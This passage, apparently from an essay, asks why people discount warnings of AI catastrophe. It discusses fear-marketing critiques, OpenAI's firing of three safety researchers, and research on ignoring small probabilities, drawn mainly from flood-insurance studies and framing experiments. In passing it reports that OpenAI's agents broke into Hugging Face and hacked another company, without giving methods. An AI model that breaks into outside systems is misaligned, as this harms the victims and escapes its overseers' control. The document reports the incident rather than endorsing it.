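Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that evidence about new technological risks will be scarce at first and that people who raise them will need to speculate, which exposes them to disapproval both as doomsayers and for their unconventional views. Yet dismissing a true warning of catastrophe would be disastrous, so for some risks a 7% chance that the warner is right would be reason enough to investigate. This is a strong argument for investigating, which takes few resources, but a much weaker one for halting an industry,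 because acting on a mistaken warning would then do great harm too.

### Whether the AI warnings are marketing

Listeners have a more specific reason to doubt the AI companies, since a product that sounds frightening may also sound powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

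In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that AI companies have enormous costs and an unproven business model, so they must persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. In Serazio's view, talk of extinction does this whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio accepts that the risks can also be real.

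If that is right, listeners learn little from a company's warning, because the company would benefit from giving it whether or not the danger were real. But that does not make the danger less likely, and listeners can turn to researchers outside the companies or to the published experiments. Serazio's account also fits investors better than the public. Most Americans want independent safety standards for AI even if they slow development, according to the polls in the previous section, and a company that frightens voters makes such rules more likely.

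Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Ball says journalists should question how the industry has framed the debate instead of assuming that those who build the technology must know best. That criticism is fair, since skill at training a model does not make someone an expert on how societies respond to danger. But Ball's examples do not support the charge against the industry. The early ones are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man worked for an AI company. Ball also cites a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the companies to stop.

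Several people have given up money or position to warn. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left in 2024, partly because warnings "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry," Fortune (2024) reports. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon told Axios he does not stand to profit if Anthropic's value rises, because he left before his shares vested.

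These sacrifices are good evidence that the people warning are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Safety-minded people seek out jobs at companies that talk about safety, read the same arguments and work alongside each other, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If so, the companies are understating the danger, as the *Crying wolf* studies would predict, but outsiders cannot check what people say in private.

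Secrecy makes warnings harder to believe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early signs of later ones months ahead. They may be warning about real progress that others cannot yet see. Listeners who cannot see the evidence have reason to be somewhat skeptical, and the companies could reduce this doubt by letting outsiders examine the models earlier.

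### Whether they distract from present harms

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading disinformation and discriminating against minorities. An editorial in *Nature* called such talk a magician's sleight of hand and said it helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Huw Price, the philosopher who wrote about cold fusion, replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors lacked expertise comparable to that of Russell and the other scientists they were dismissing, and so could not justify such certainty. His reply challenges the editors' certainty but leaves open whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

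Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants, summarised by SciTechDaily. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present harms and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The same pattern held outside the experiments in October 2026. After a month of headlines about extinction, far more American voters saw AI as a threat to workers than as a danger to humanity's future.

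The experiments measured what readers worry about shortly after seeing a few headlines. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other work among legislators, who have limited time, and foundations, which have limited money. But some measures, including independent testing and incident reporting, would help both that work and efforts to prevent extinction.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

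An employee who warns can also lose their job, whether or not the danger is real. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

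OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied retreating from its safety commitments.

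Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers say that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They deny leaking to the news site The Information and say they followed the working norms of the time. They fear that their former colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed.

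Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said. A company has legitimate secrets, and some details of a hack could help the next attacker. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, and OpenAI has refused to be specific, so they have to guess. They may also remember that in 2024 it dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. An anonymous channel would have been little use to Korbak, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and METR had to know who he was for him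 to do that job.

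## When a small probability is treated as zero

A person can trust the source of a warning, accept the stated probability and still do nothing, because the number seems too small to think about. Researchers use the term "threshold of concern" for the probability below which a person treats a risk as if it were zero.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is different from underestimating them. The house with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 flood shows the difference. An owner who wrongly puts the chance at one in a thousand will refuse the $800 policy but should accept one at $50, because by their estimate the expected loss is $100 a year. An owner with a threshold of 2% may know that the true chance is 1% and still refuse the $50 policy, because they don't compare the price with the expected loss at all. A subsidy can therefore persuade the first owner but not the second, who will buy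 insurance only if something lowers the threshold or makes the probability look bigger, for example by stating the chance of a flood over many years.

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that few people bought federal flood insurance in the US, even though the government heavily subsidised the rates. This is consistent with people ignoring risks below some threshold of probability, but also with their not knowing about the offer, and many didn't.

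### Optimism bias

Slovic and colleagues give several examples of optimism bias, the tendency to think a danger will mostly strike others. The great majority of people believe they drive better than average. People also tend to think they are more likely than average to live past 80 and less likely to be harmed by the products they use. Experience encourages these beliefs. A driver who speeds and follows too closely gets home safely on trip after trip, and hears about accidents only when they happen to someone else.

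Optimism can push a person's estimate of a risk below the threshold at which they take it seriously. If a homeowner treats any risk below 0.5% as zero, a modest error, such as estimating a 1% risk at 0.4%, is enough to make them ignore it. *High Stakes Decision Making* similarly argues that individuals and firms who assume a disaster will not happen to them are in effect setting its probability at or near zero.

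But people often overestimate rare dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people asked how many Americans die from various causes overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Floods seem to follow the same pattern. *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains*, which models where Europeans settle, assumes from earlier findings that households overestimate the probability of a flood about fivefold and underestimate the damage by about a fifth. Such a household would estimate its expected loss at about four times the true figure (5 × 0.8). It should therefore be eager to insure, and if it isn't, the reason can't be that it underestimates the risk.

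### Evidence for a threshold

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports the best-known early experiments. Theil describes the design in *To Insure or not to Insure*. Participants imagined drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000. One urn held a single blue ball, and anyone who drew it would lose 1,000 points. Another held 250 blue balls, and anyone who drew one of them would lose 4 points. The expected loss from every urn was 1 point, as was the price of insurance. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones, even though insurance is meant mainly for large, unlikely losses.

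Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. People may treat a probability below some threshold as zero, or each further point lost may hurt less than the one before, so that losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one.

The result has not held up well. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices but used money instead of points and stated each probability as a number of losses per thousand. About 60% insured against the rarest and largest loss, compared with 28% against the most likely and smallest. Theil concluded that the original preference was an artefact of the urns and points. *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, 2008) also found that people bought more insurance against the less likely losses when the expected loss was the same. The urn experiments are therefore weak evidence that people in general neglect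 small probabilities.

Evidence from real homeowners is harder to blame on the format. In the 1970s a team that included the economist Howard Kunreuther and the psychologist Paul Slovic interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the US and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. About half of them had insurance against the hazard. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report that many knew nothing about the insurance on offer or were wrong about its terms, and that many had little idea how likely or how damaging a disaster would be. Even those with firm ideas about the risk and the price often chose differently from what expected utility theory predicts. (Expected utility is like expected loss, except that it also counts how badly each loss would hurt.)

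Many of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster, so they were not simply counting on a bailout. When asked about their decisions, people said they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic thought this was understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every remote threat.

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), in which participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. Since 4 cents is hardly worth thinking about, the researchers raised the loss to $40. The same split appeared and lasted through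 50 rounds.

An average can hide such a split. If half the participants bid nothing and half bid 80 cents against an expected loss of 40 cents, the average bid of 40 cents looks sensible, although nobody bid that amount. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) found the same split with much larger sums at stake. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

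In an online experiment, researchers measured the threshold probability below which people treat a risk as zero. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine a house that could suffer €60,000 of flood damage, with no government compensation, and to state the most they would pay for insurance as the yearly probability rose from 1 in 10,000. Fifty-nine refused insurance at every probability. About 80% of the other 982 would already pay something at 1 in 10,000, so their thresholds were lower than that. About a quarter of the whole sample would therefore not pay even €1 at 1 in 10,000, where the expected loss was €6.

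Homeowners who worried about flooding, or expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds. Income and education made no difference. The measurements are noisy, since nearly half of the 982 homeowners at least once offered more for insurance against a less likely flood than against a more likely one.

### The cost of finding out

Ignoring a small risk can also be rational. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) argues that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which creates a threshold below which people ignore the risk. An earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), gives a property owner three options: ignore insurance, look into it and then decide, or buy a policy straight away and trust that the price is fair.

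Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that their house has a 1% yearly flood risk, and a 95% chance that it cannot flood at all. If the risk is real, the $800 policy is worth $1,300 to this owner, a gain of $500 a year. Finding out would take a day of reading flood maps and calling insurers, which the owner would pay $100 to avoid. The expected gain from finding out is 0.05 × $500, or $25 in the first year, so it isn't worth the effort. Buying the policy without checking would be worse, because it would probably waste $800.

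The search would break even if the owner put the chance of being on risky land at 20%, since 0.20 × $500 is $100. The overall flood probability would then be 0.20 × 1%, or 1 in 500 a year. This is the owner's threshold, and it comes from ordinary costs and benefits, with no error of judgement.

But the example depends on counting only one year. What the owner learns stays useful, and over ten years the expected gain is about $250, well above the $100 cost. Neglect would remain rational only if the search were much more trouble than a day of phone calls, or if the owner were about to move.

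People seem to make little effort to learn probabilities. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment on risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for them. They also describe a study in which Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the safety of an imaginary chemical plant. Participants did not distinguish between a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal release and a 1 in 10 million chance. Someone who cannot use a number has little reason to look for it. But the effort of searching cannot explain the zero bids in the experiments where the researchers told participants the probability.

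### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, appears to predict the opposite of neglect. According to the theory, people choose as if they replaced each probability with a decision weight, and small probabilities get too much weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight, which for losses is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

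This part of the theory gives a 1% probability a weight of about 4%, so it predicts that the owner will treat the flood as roughly four times as likely as it is and want to insure.

The conflict is partly only apparent. Kahneman and Tversky said in their 1979 paper that people may either ignore or overweight a very unlikely event, and that the theory does not settle which. *Rediscovering Risk* likewise warns that near zero "all bets are off". McClelland and colleagues found both responses, with one group of people ignoring such events and another overweighting them.

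Whether people neglect a small probability also depends on how they learn about the risk. Prospect theory rests mainly on decisions from description, in which the researcher states the probabilities. In life, people often make decisions from experience, with only their own past to go on. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared the two in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one problem, much like a decision about buying insurance, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read these figures, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn what each option did by pressing buttons that drew sample outcomes.

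Participants typically sampled each option about seven times. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the large loss. Similarly, a homeowner who lives for 30 years on land with a 1% yearly flood risk has a 74% chance of never being flooded there. A flood forecast therefore conflicts with the experience of people who have mostly had dry years.

This distinction helps explain why people neglect the risk of real floods but give too much weight to small risks in laboratory experiments. It does not explain why some participants bid nothing even after researchers had told them the odds, so a minority probably do treat probabilities below some threshold as zero.

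### Evidence against widespread neglect

Several large studies suggest that most people do respond to small probabilities. In *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) let 1,346 adults in Florida choose whether to insure an imaginary house over ten periods. In each period, the house faced a 4% chance of a hurricane that would do $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2,000. Insurance cost $1,600, $2,000 or $2,400, depending on the group.

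In the experiment, 60% of participants insured in all ten periods. Another 3% never insured but faced the highest price, at which refusing can be reasonable. These two groups make up the 63% whose choices were consistent with expected utility theory. Across the three prices, only about 9% never insured, so few people can have consistently treated a 4% chance as zero. Kunreuther and Pauly caution that the 63% may have followed some other rule, such as buying peace of mind. The bigger limitation is that 4% is a high probability for a disaster, and the experiment told participants the probability, so they didn't have to find it out themselves.

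People who buy flood insurance seem to overweight the risk. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 100,000 US households with flood policies. It found that 77% had insured at least the full cost of replacing their home, at premiums well above the expected payout, and that over 94% had chosen one of the two lowest deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays). Overweighting small probabilities helped explain these choices. But everyone in the data had bought a policy, so the study leaves out homeowners who treated the flood risk as zero and bought no insurance.

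*Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks* (Mankaï, Marchand and Le, 2023) combined 38 studies of how much people say they would pay to insure against losses with a probability of 5% or less. On average, people said they would pay 87% of the expected loss. Insurers have to charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs, so someone willing to pay only this average amount would go uninsured.

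Average offers varied greatly by method and country. They were 64% of the expected loss in surveys and 146% in experiments, and 45% in China compared with 159% in Germany. People also offered more, relative to the expected loss, when the researchers told them the probability and when it was very small. That pattern is hard to reconcile with most people treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, but it is consistent with a minority who bid nothing and a larger group who overpay when told the odds.

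No existing theory is good at predicting what a particular person will do. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used them in seventeen models, including expected utility and a version of prospect theory. All seventeen predicted the same people's insurance choices poorly, often less accurately than random guesses.

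### Bundling rare perils with common ones

If the probability of a flood falls below the threshold, the probability of a flood or some more common loss might still exceed it. Kunreuther and Pauly therefore recommend bundling, which means covering several risks in one policy. They point out that American insurers combined cover for tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail in the 1930s. Few people bought the policy until a hurricane hit New England in 1938, after which many homeowners wanted it and many banks required it for a mortgage. So the precedent does not show that bundling by itself persuades people to buy insurance.

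Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people would pay more for insurance when risks were bundled. *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks* (Robinson and Botzen, 2023) reports that participants in a 1977 experiment would spend 30% more on a combined policy than on two separate ones, while in a 1979 study, people who would pay less for the combination outnumbered those who would pay more. Most participants in these studies were students.

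Robinson and Botzen, who also ran the Dutch threshold experiment, put the question to 597 homeowners in the Netherlands and the UK. The yearly chance was 1 in 1,250 for a flood, 1 in 2,000 for a fire and 1 in 100 for a burglary. They set the damage so that each risk had the same expected loss, €64 in the Dutch version. Bundling the three risks raised the chance of making at least one claim to about 1.1% a year, roughly fourteen times the chance of a flood alone.

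Bundling the three policies did not raise demand. Dutch homeowners would pay about as much for the bundle as for the three policies separately, and British homeowners would pay less. In the UK, 55% would pay more than the expected loss for flood insurance alone, but only 43% would do so for the bundle. Bundling was meant to attract people who would not pay the expected loss for flood cover, and 18% of them in the Netherlands and 8% in the UK would buy the bundle at a price equal to its expected loss. In the UK, they were outnumbered by people who would pay the expected loss for flood cover alone but not for the bundle.

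One reason may be that people think less about flooding when other perils are covered too. People who had been flooded were willing to pay more for flood insurance on its own, but not significantly more for the bundle. Bundling still protects people, because they do not have to choose flood cover separately. About 95% of UK homeowners have it, because standard home insurance includes it and lenders require it.

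### Whether AI falls below the threshold

Prominent AI warners give probabilities too high for this explanation to apply. Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 flood risk that three-quarters of the Dutch homeowners would pay to insure against. But the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, lower than any flood risk in the Dutch experiment. Someone who accepts their estimate could easily treat the danger as zero, despite the enormous expected loss.

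Most of the public does not treat the chance of an AI catastrophe as zero either, judging by the polls, and some of those who told pollsters they were unconcerned had presumably thought about the danger and judged it remote. The high level of worry is roughly what the research on description would predict, since people have only been told about AI catastrophe and have never lived through one. Vagueness about the odds may add to the worry. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, more people were willing to pay for protection when the probability was uncertain, and those who were willing offered more. Raising the uncertain probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay, and worry mattered much more than the probability they had in mind. If people respond to AI in the same way, settling whether the chance is 0.4% or 10% would have little effect on how much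 protection they want.

The explanation that people avoid the effort of finding out fits AI better, at least for voters. Working out how likely an AI catastrophe is would take far longer than calling an insurer, because the evidence is technical and the experts disagree. The answer would also be of little use to someone with one vote among millions, so even a worried voter may reasonably decide not to look into the subject.

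A national government has no such excuse for ignoring a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the US spent $10 million on an inquiry with a one-in-a-million chance of prompting action that saved the country's 340 million people. The inquiry would save 340 lives on average. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the benefit would be worth $3.4 billion, or 340 times the cost. President Trump's dismissal of the risk may reflect a considered view, but the cost of an inquiry would be a poor reason not to investigate further.

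If the heads of the AI companies mean what they have signed and said, they cannot be treating the risk as zero. Optimism bias is a more plausible explanation in their case. Each may believe that their own company is more careful than its rivals and that any catastrophe will come from someone else's system, much as most drivers believe they are better than average. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful. This belief would let them take the danger seriously and keep building, though no experiment has shown that they hold it.

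## Framing: how the same risk is stated

A homeowner who ignores a 1% yearly chance of a flood may take notice of the same risk stated over the length of a mortgage, because the larger number may exceed their threshold of concern. Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, describes a 1978 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people were more willing to wear a seat belt when they read the chance of serious injury over a lifetime of car trips instead of a single trip.

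The larger number is the cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens at least once over a stated number of years. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of escaping for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of flooding at least once in 25 years, and a 26% chance over the 30 years of a typical American mortgage. Adding the yearly chances would give 25% and 30%, which is too high because it counts a home again each time it floods.

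Even specialists get cumulative risk slightly wrong. Kunreuther and Meyer suggest telling homeowners that a hurricane with a 1-in-100 chance of striking each year has a "greater than 1-in-4" chance of striking within 25 years, but the chance does not pass 1 in 4 until the 29th year. Kunreuther's later slides (2021) give 1 in 5, which is closer.

### Experiments with a 30-year figure

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) provides the main evidence that stating a risk over a longer period changes decisions. It reports six online experiments. In the basic version, participants started each round with $95 and faced a 1% chance of losing $45. They could avoid the risk by paying 45 cents, which equals the expected loss. They made this choice in 15 rounds, and after each one they learned whether the loss had occurred. Some participants read that the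 chance of a loss was 1% per round, others that it was 26% over 30 rounds. From the second experiment on, the loss was a flood, the payment was an insurance premium and each round was a year.

The table shows how many people chose protection in the first round.

| Experiment | Told 1% a year | Increase when told 26% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abstract gamble, 1,076 people | 58% | 11.7 percentage points |
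| 2. Flood insurance, 2,076 people | 62% | 15.2 percentage points |
| 3. Flood insurance, with losses carried into later rounds, 1,051 people | 56% | 12.5 percentage points |
| 4. As in 2, but with people from flood-prone US counties, 1,019 people | 72% | 5.7 percentage points |

The smaller increase in flood-prone counties matters most for policy. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest it was small because so many people there already bought insurance, leaving fewer to persuade. That explains only part of the difference, because the 30-year figure persuaded about 40% of those who would otherwise have gone without insurance in the second experiment (15.2 of 38), but only about 20% in the flood-prone counties (5.7 of 28).

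Earlier studies had suggested that the effect might fade as people came to rely on their own experience of dry years. The researchers predicted that it would last, and it mostly did. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same through all 15 rounds except round 5, when it vanished after people in the flood-prone counties saw a flood in round 4. This was apparently because many insured people dropped their cover straight after a flood, perhaps thinking another was unlikely so soon.

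Fifteen rounds in one sitting are a weak test of how 15 dry years would affect people. The stakes were also smaller than they look, since only about one participant in 100 played for real money. But Chaudhry and colleagues cite earlier research in which paying only some participants motivated people as effectively as paying everyone.

### How long the period should be

Stating a risk over a longer period makes the probability larger but the event more remote. In their fifth experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues told 1,081 people about the same 1% yearly risk, stated over different periods. Compared with the yearly figure, purchases were 14.1 percentage points higher when the risk was stated as 5% over five years, 16.0 points higher for 10% over ten years, 17.3 for 26% over 30 years and 16.8 for 87% over 200 years. Extending the period beyond five years had no further effect that could be distinguished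 from chance.

The last experiment varied the stated chance and the time period independently. Each of 2,303 people read a chance between 1% and 87% over either ten or 200 years. Raising the stated chance from 1% to 87% increased purchases by about 34 percentage points when the period was ten years, but by only about 17 points when it was 200 years. People therefore took some account of the period, but mainly when the stated chance was above 50%. Below that, they responded much the same to both periods.

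People should have responded very differently to a 26% chance over ten years than to a 26% chance over 200 years. The first is about 3% a year, and the second is about 0.15% a year, one-twentieth of the risk.

Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that when the yearly risk is 1% or more, there is little need to state the cumulative risk over more than five or ten years. Most participants also said they preferred a period of ten years or less. A 0.1% yearly risk adds up to only 1% over ten years, which people may still ignore, so the researchers suggest using a longer period. They also warn that people might come to disregard very long periods.

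Stating the risk over a short period also has a drawback. Participants told the flood risk over five years bought noticeably less insurance just after round 5, and those told the risk over ten years did the same after round 10. Some seemed to believe they were safe once the period had passed without a flood.

### Weaker results, and the effect of photographs

Other researchers have had less success with cumulative figures. *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand* (Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, 2021) tested them on Dutch homeowners, alone and together with two visual aids, a ladder that ranks risks and a grid that pictures the odds. On average, none of these changed how much insurance people wanted. The reframing tended to raise demand among younger homeowners and those more worried about climate change, and to lower it among older and less worried ones. If that pattern is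 real, the same message would put off some of the people it is meant to persuade. But subgroup differences are more likely than an overall effect to appear by chance, so another study should confirm the pattern.

One possible reason for the different results is that serious floods are rarer in the Netherlands. Robinson and Botzen's bundling experiment used a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250, which is only 2.4% over 30 years, and a number that small may not change anyone's mind.

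Bradt compared a cumulative figure with an emotional message and with training in probability. The participants, 320 Americans in the final sample, imagined owning a $300,000 house on the coast with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage. The expected loss was $62.50 a month. Bradt randomly divided them into four groups and asked the most they would pay for insurance:

- The control group read only the yearly probability. Its members would pay $58.30 a month on average.
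- A second group also read that the chance was about 26% over 30 years. Bradt could not distinguish the effect of this from zero.
- A third group read the 30-year figure along with facts about coastal flooding and recent hurricanes, and saw photographs of floods. Its average was the highest, at $71.46. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Bradt estimated that the message added $12.50 a month.
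- A fourth group learned to think of a percentage as a frequency, such as 1 in 100. Its average was the lowest, at $49.63, and the adjusted effect was a fall of $10.74, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Bradt suggests that the training backfired because it drew attention to how small the risk was. The training may also have helped people see the risk accurately and decide they could accept it, so their lower offers for insurance don't show that it made their decisions worse.

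The emotional message seems to have worked partly through worry. When Bradt accounted for how worried people were about the flood and how much they wanted to prevent the loss, the message's effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The result supports Kunreuther and Meyer's advice to show graphic photographs of past floods, but the third group received photographs, facts and the 30-year figure together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the photographs. It is also much weaker evidence than the experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, because it had about 80 people in each group and no real money at stake.

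### Evidence from real homes

Bradt reports that about 49% of households in high-risk areas of the US have federal flood insurance. If the 5.7-point increase from the flood-prone counties carried over fully to these households, the share would rise to about 55%. It might not, because real households have other uses for the money and many more demands on their attention. Chaudhry and colleagues left whether it would to future research.

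The nearest field evidence comes from giving people information about a home's flood risk, which is a bigger change than restating a number they already have. *Expecting Climate Change* describes an experiment in which the property website Redfin randomised this information among 17.5 million users. It reports that the information influenced which homes people searched for, bid on and bought, and that buyers would give up other features for a lower flood risk. So people do use risk information when they get it while making a decision. But the experiment compared having the information with not having it, and did not test whether a 30-year figure works better than a yearly one.

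Homeowners also buy more insurance in response to new information, at least when a legal requirement comes with it. Mulder (2021, *Mismeasuring Risk*) studied American homes that revised maps had newly placed in a floodplain. Within two years, the share with flood insurance more than doubled relative to homes that remained outside. Part of this increase occurred because lenders require many floodplain owners to insure, so it overstates the effect of the information alone. A doubling can also be a small change in percentage points. If 5% of owners had insurance at first, doubling would add five points, less than the cumulative figure added in the flood-prone counties.

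Mulder also found that a 1% rise in premiums reduced renewals by 0.17 percentage points. If cutting premiums increases renewals at the same rate, it would take a cut of about a third to raise them by 5.7 points. A change of wording that had half that effect in practice would still be good value, but it would leave a large share of floodplain households uninsured.

### Restating a 10% risk from AI

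Evan Hubinger estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade. That cumulative probability is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1.05% (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). This is close to the 1% yearly chance of a "hundred-year flood", which American flood maps use to mark high-risk land.

A campaigner could restate the same constant risk as 27% over 30 years, and an opponent as about 1 in 35,000 per day. The flood experiments suggest the campaigner would gain little, because stating the risk over ten years worked about as well as stating it over 30. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% leaves even less room for restating, since it already covers the period to 2100.

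The 27% figure also depends on the yearly risk staying the same, which is a reasonable approximation for many floods but a poor one for AI. AI systems are changing quickly, and so are the safeguards. When the risk differs from year to year, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year for five years and then, as systems become more capable, about 1.9% a year for the next five. The total over ten years is still 10%, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first five years is only 1%, compared with about 5% at a constant rate. Governments would have more time to prepare than the constant rate implies. If developers then learned to control superintelligence and the risk fell to 0.1% a year, the chance over 30 years would be about 12%, less than half the campaigner's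 figure.

Disagreement about whether the danger exists at all causes a different problem, because the constant-rate formula then overstates the long-run risk. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one in ten chance that the people warning about AI are right and the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, and a nine in ten chance that there is no risk. For this voter, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. Putting 1% into the constant-rate formula gives 26% over 30 years. But the voter's real estimate over 30 years is just under 10%, and it can't exceed 10% over any period, because the voter is 90% sure that there is no danger.

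The formula fails here because it assumes that each year's risk is independent. That is roughly true of weather, but a question such as whether superintelligence can be controlled may have one answer that holds for every year. Someone reporting an AI estimate should therefore give it over the forecaster's intended period and say how widely other forecasters disagree, instead of compounding it into a larger number.

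A deadline could also mislead people once it passes. If people treat a warning about the next ten years as the flood participants treated theirs, some will conclude in 2036 that the danger is over, even if AI systems are far more capable by then.

### Tests of messages about AI

Research on AI messages has mostly compared topics, such as extinction and jobs, rather than ways of stating the same probability. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

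Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of six.

The test measured which messages people found more compelling than others. It did not measure concern about AI, support for any policy or behaviour. Because the ranking is only relative, it can't show whether all of the messages would persuade people to act, or none. A message about extinction could also rank last with the public as a whole and still produce the most committed activists, and a movement needs only a small minority. Trippenbach and colleagues would have learned more by showing each person a single message and counting how many then signed a real petition.

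The researchers' own focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the extinction message did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from studies of other subjects and did not test them on AI. The explanations may also be out of date. The survey took place in October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents hacked another company and Coxon resigned, and an extinction message that seemed abstract then might do better now.

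The University of Zurich experiments on AI headlines did measure concern, and headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. This is compatible with the American ranking, because people can become more worried about extinction and still be more willing to act on something else. Neither team measured whether people then acted. This evidence on AI therefore includes no equivalent of the insurance experiments, in which people at least had to give up some money to be protected.

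### When a frame informs and when it manipulates

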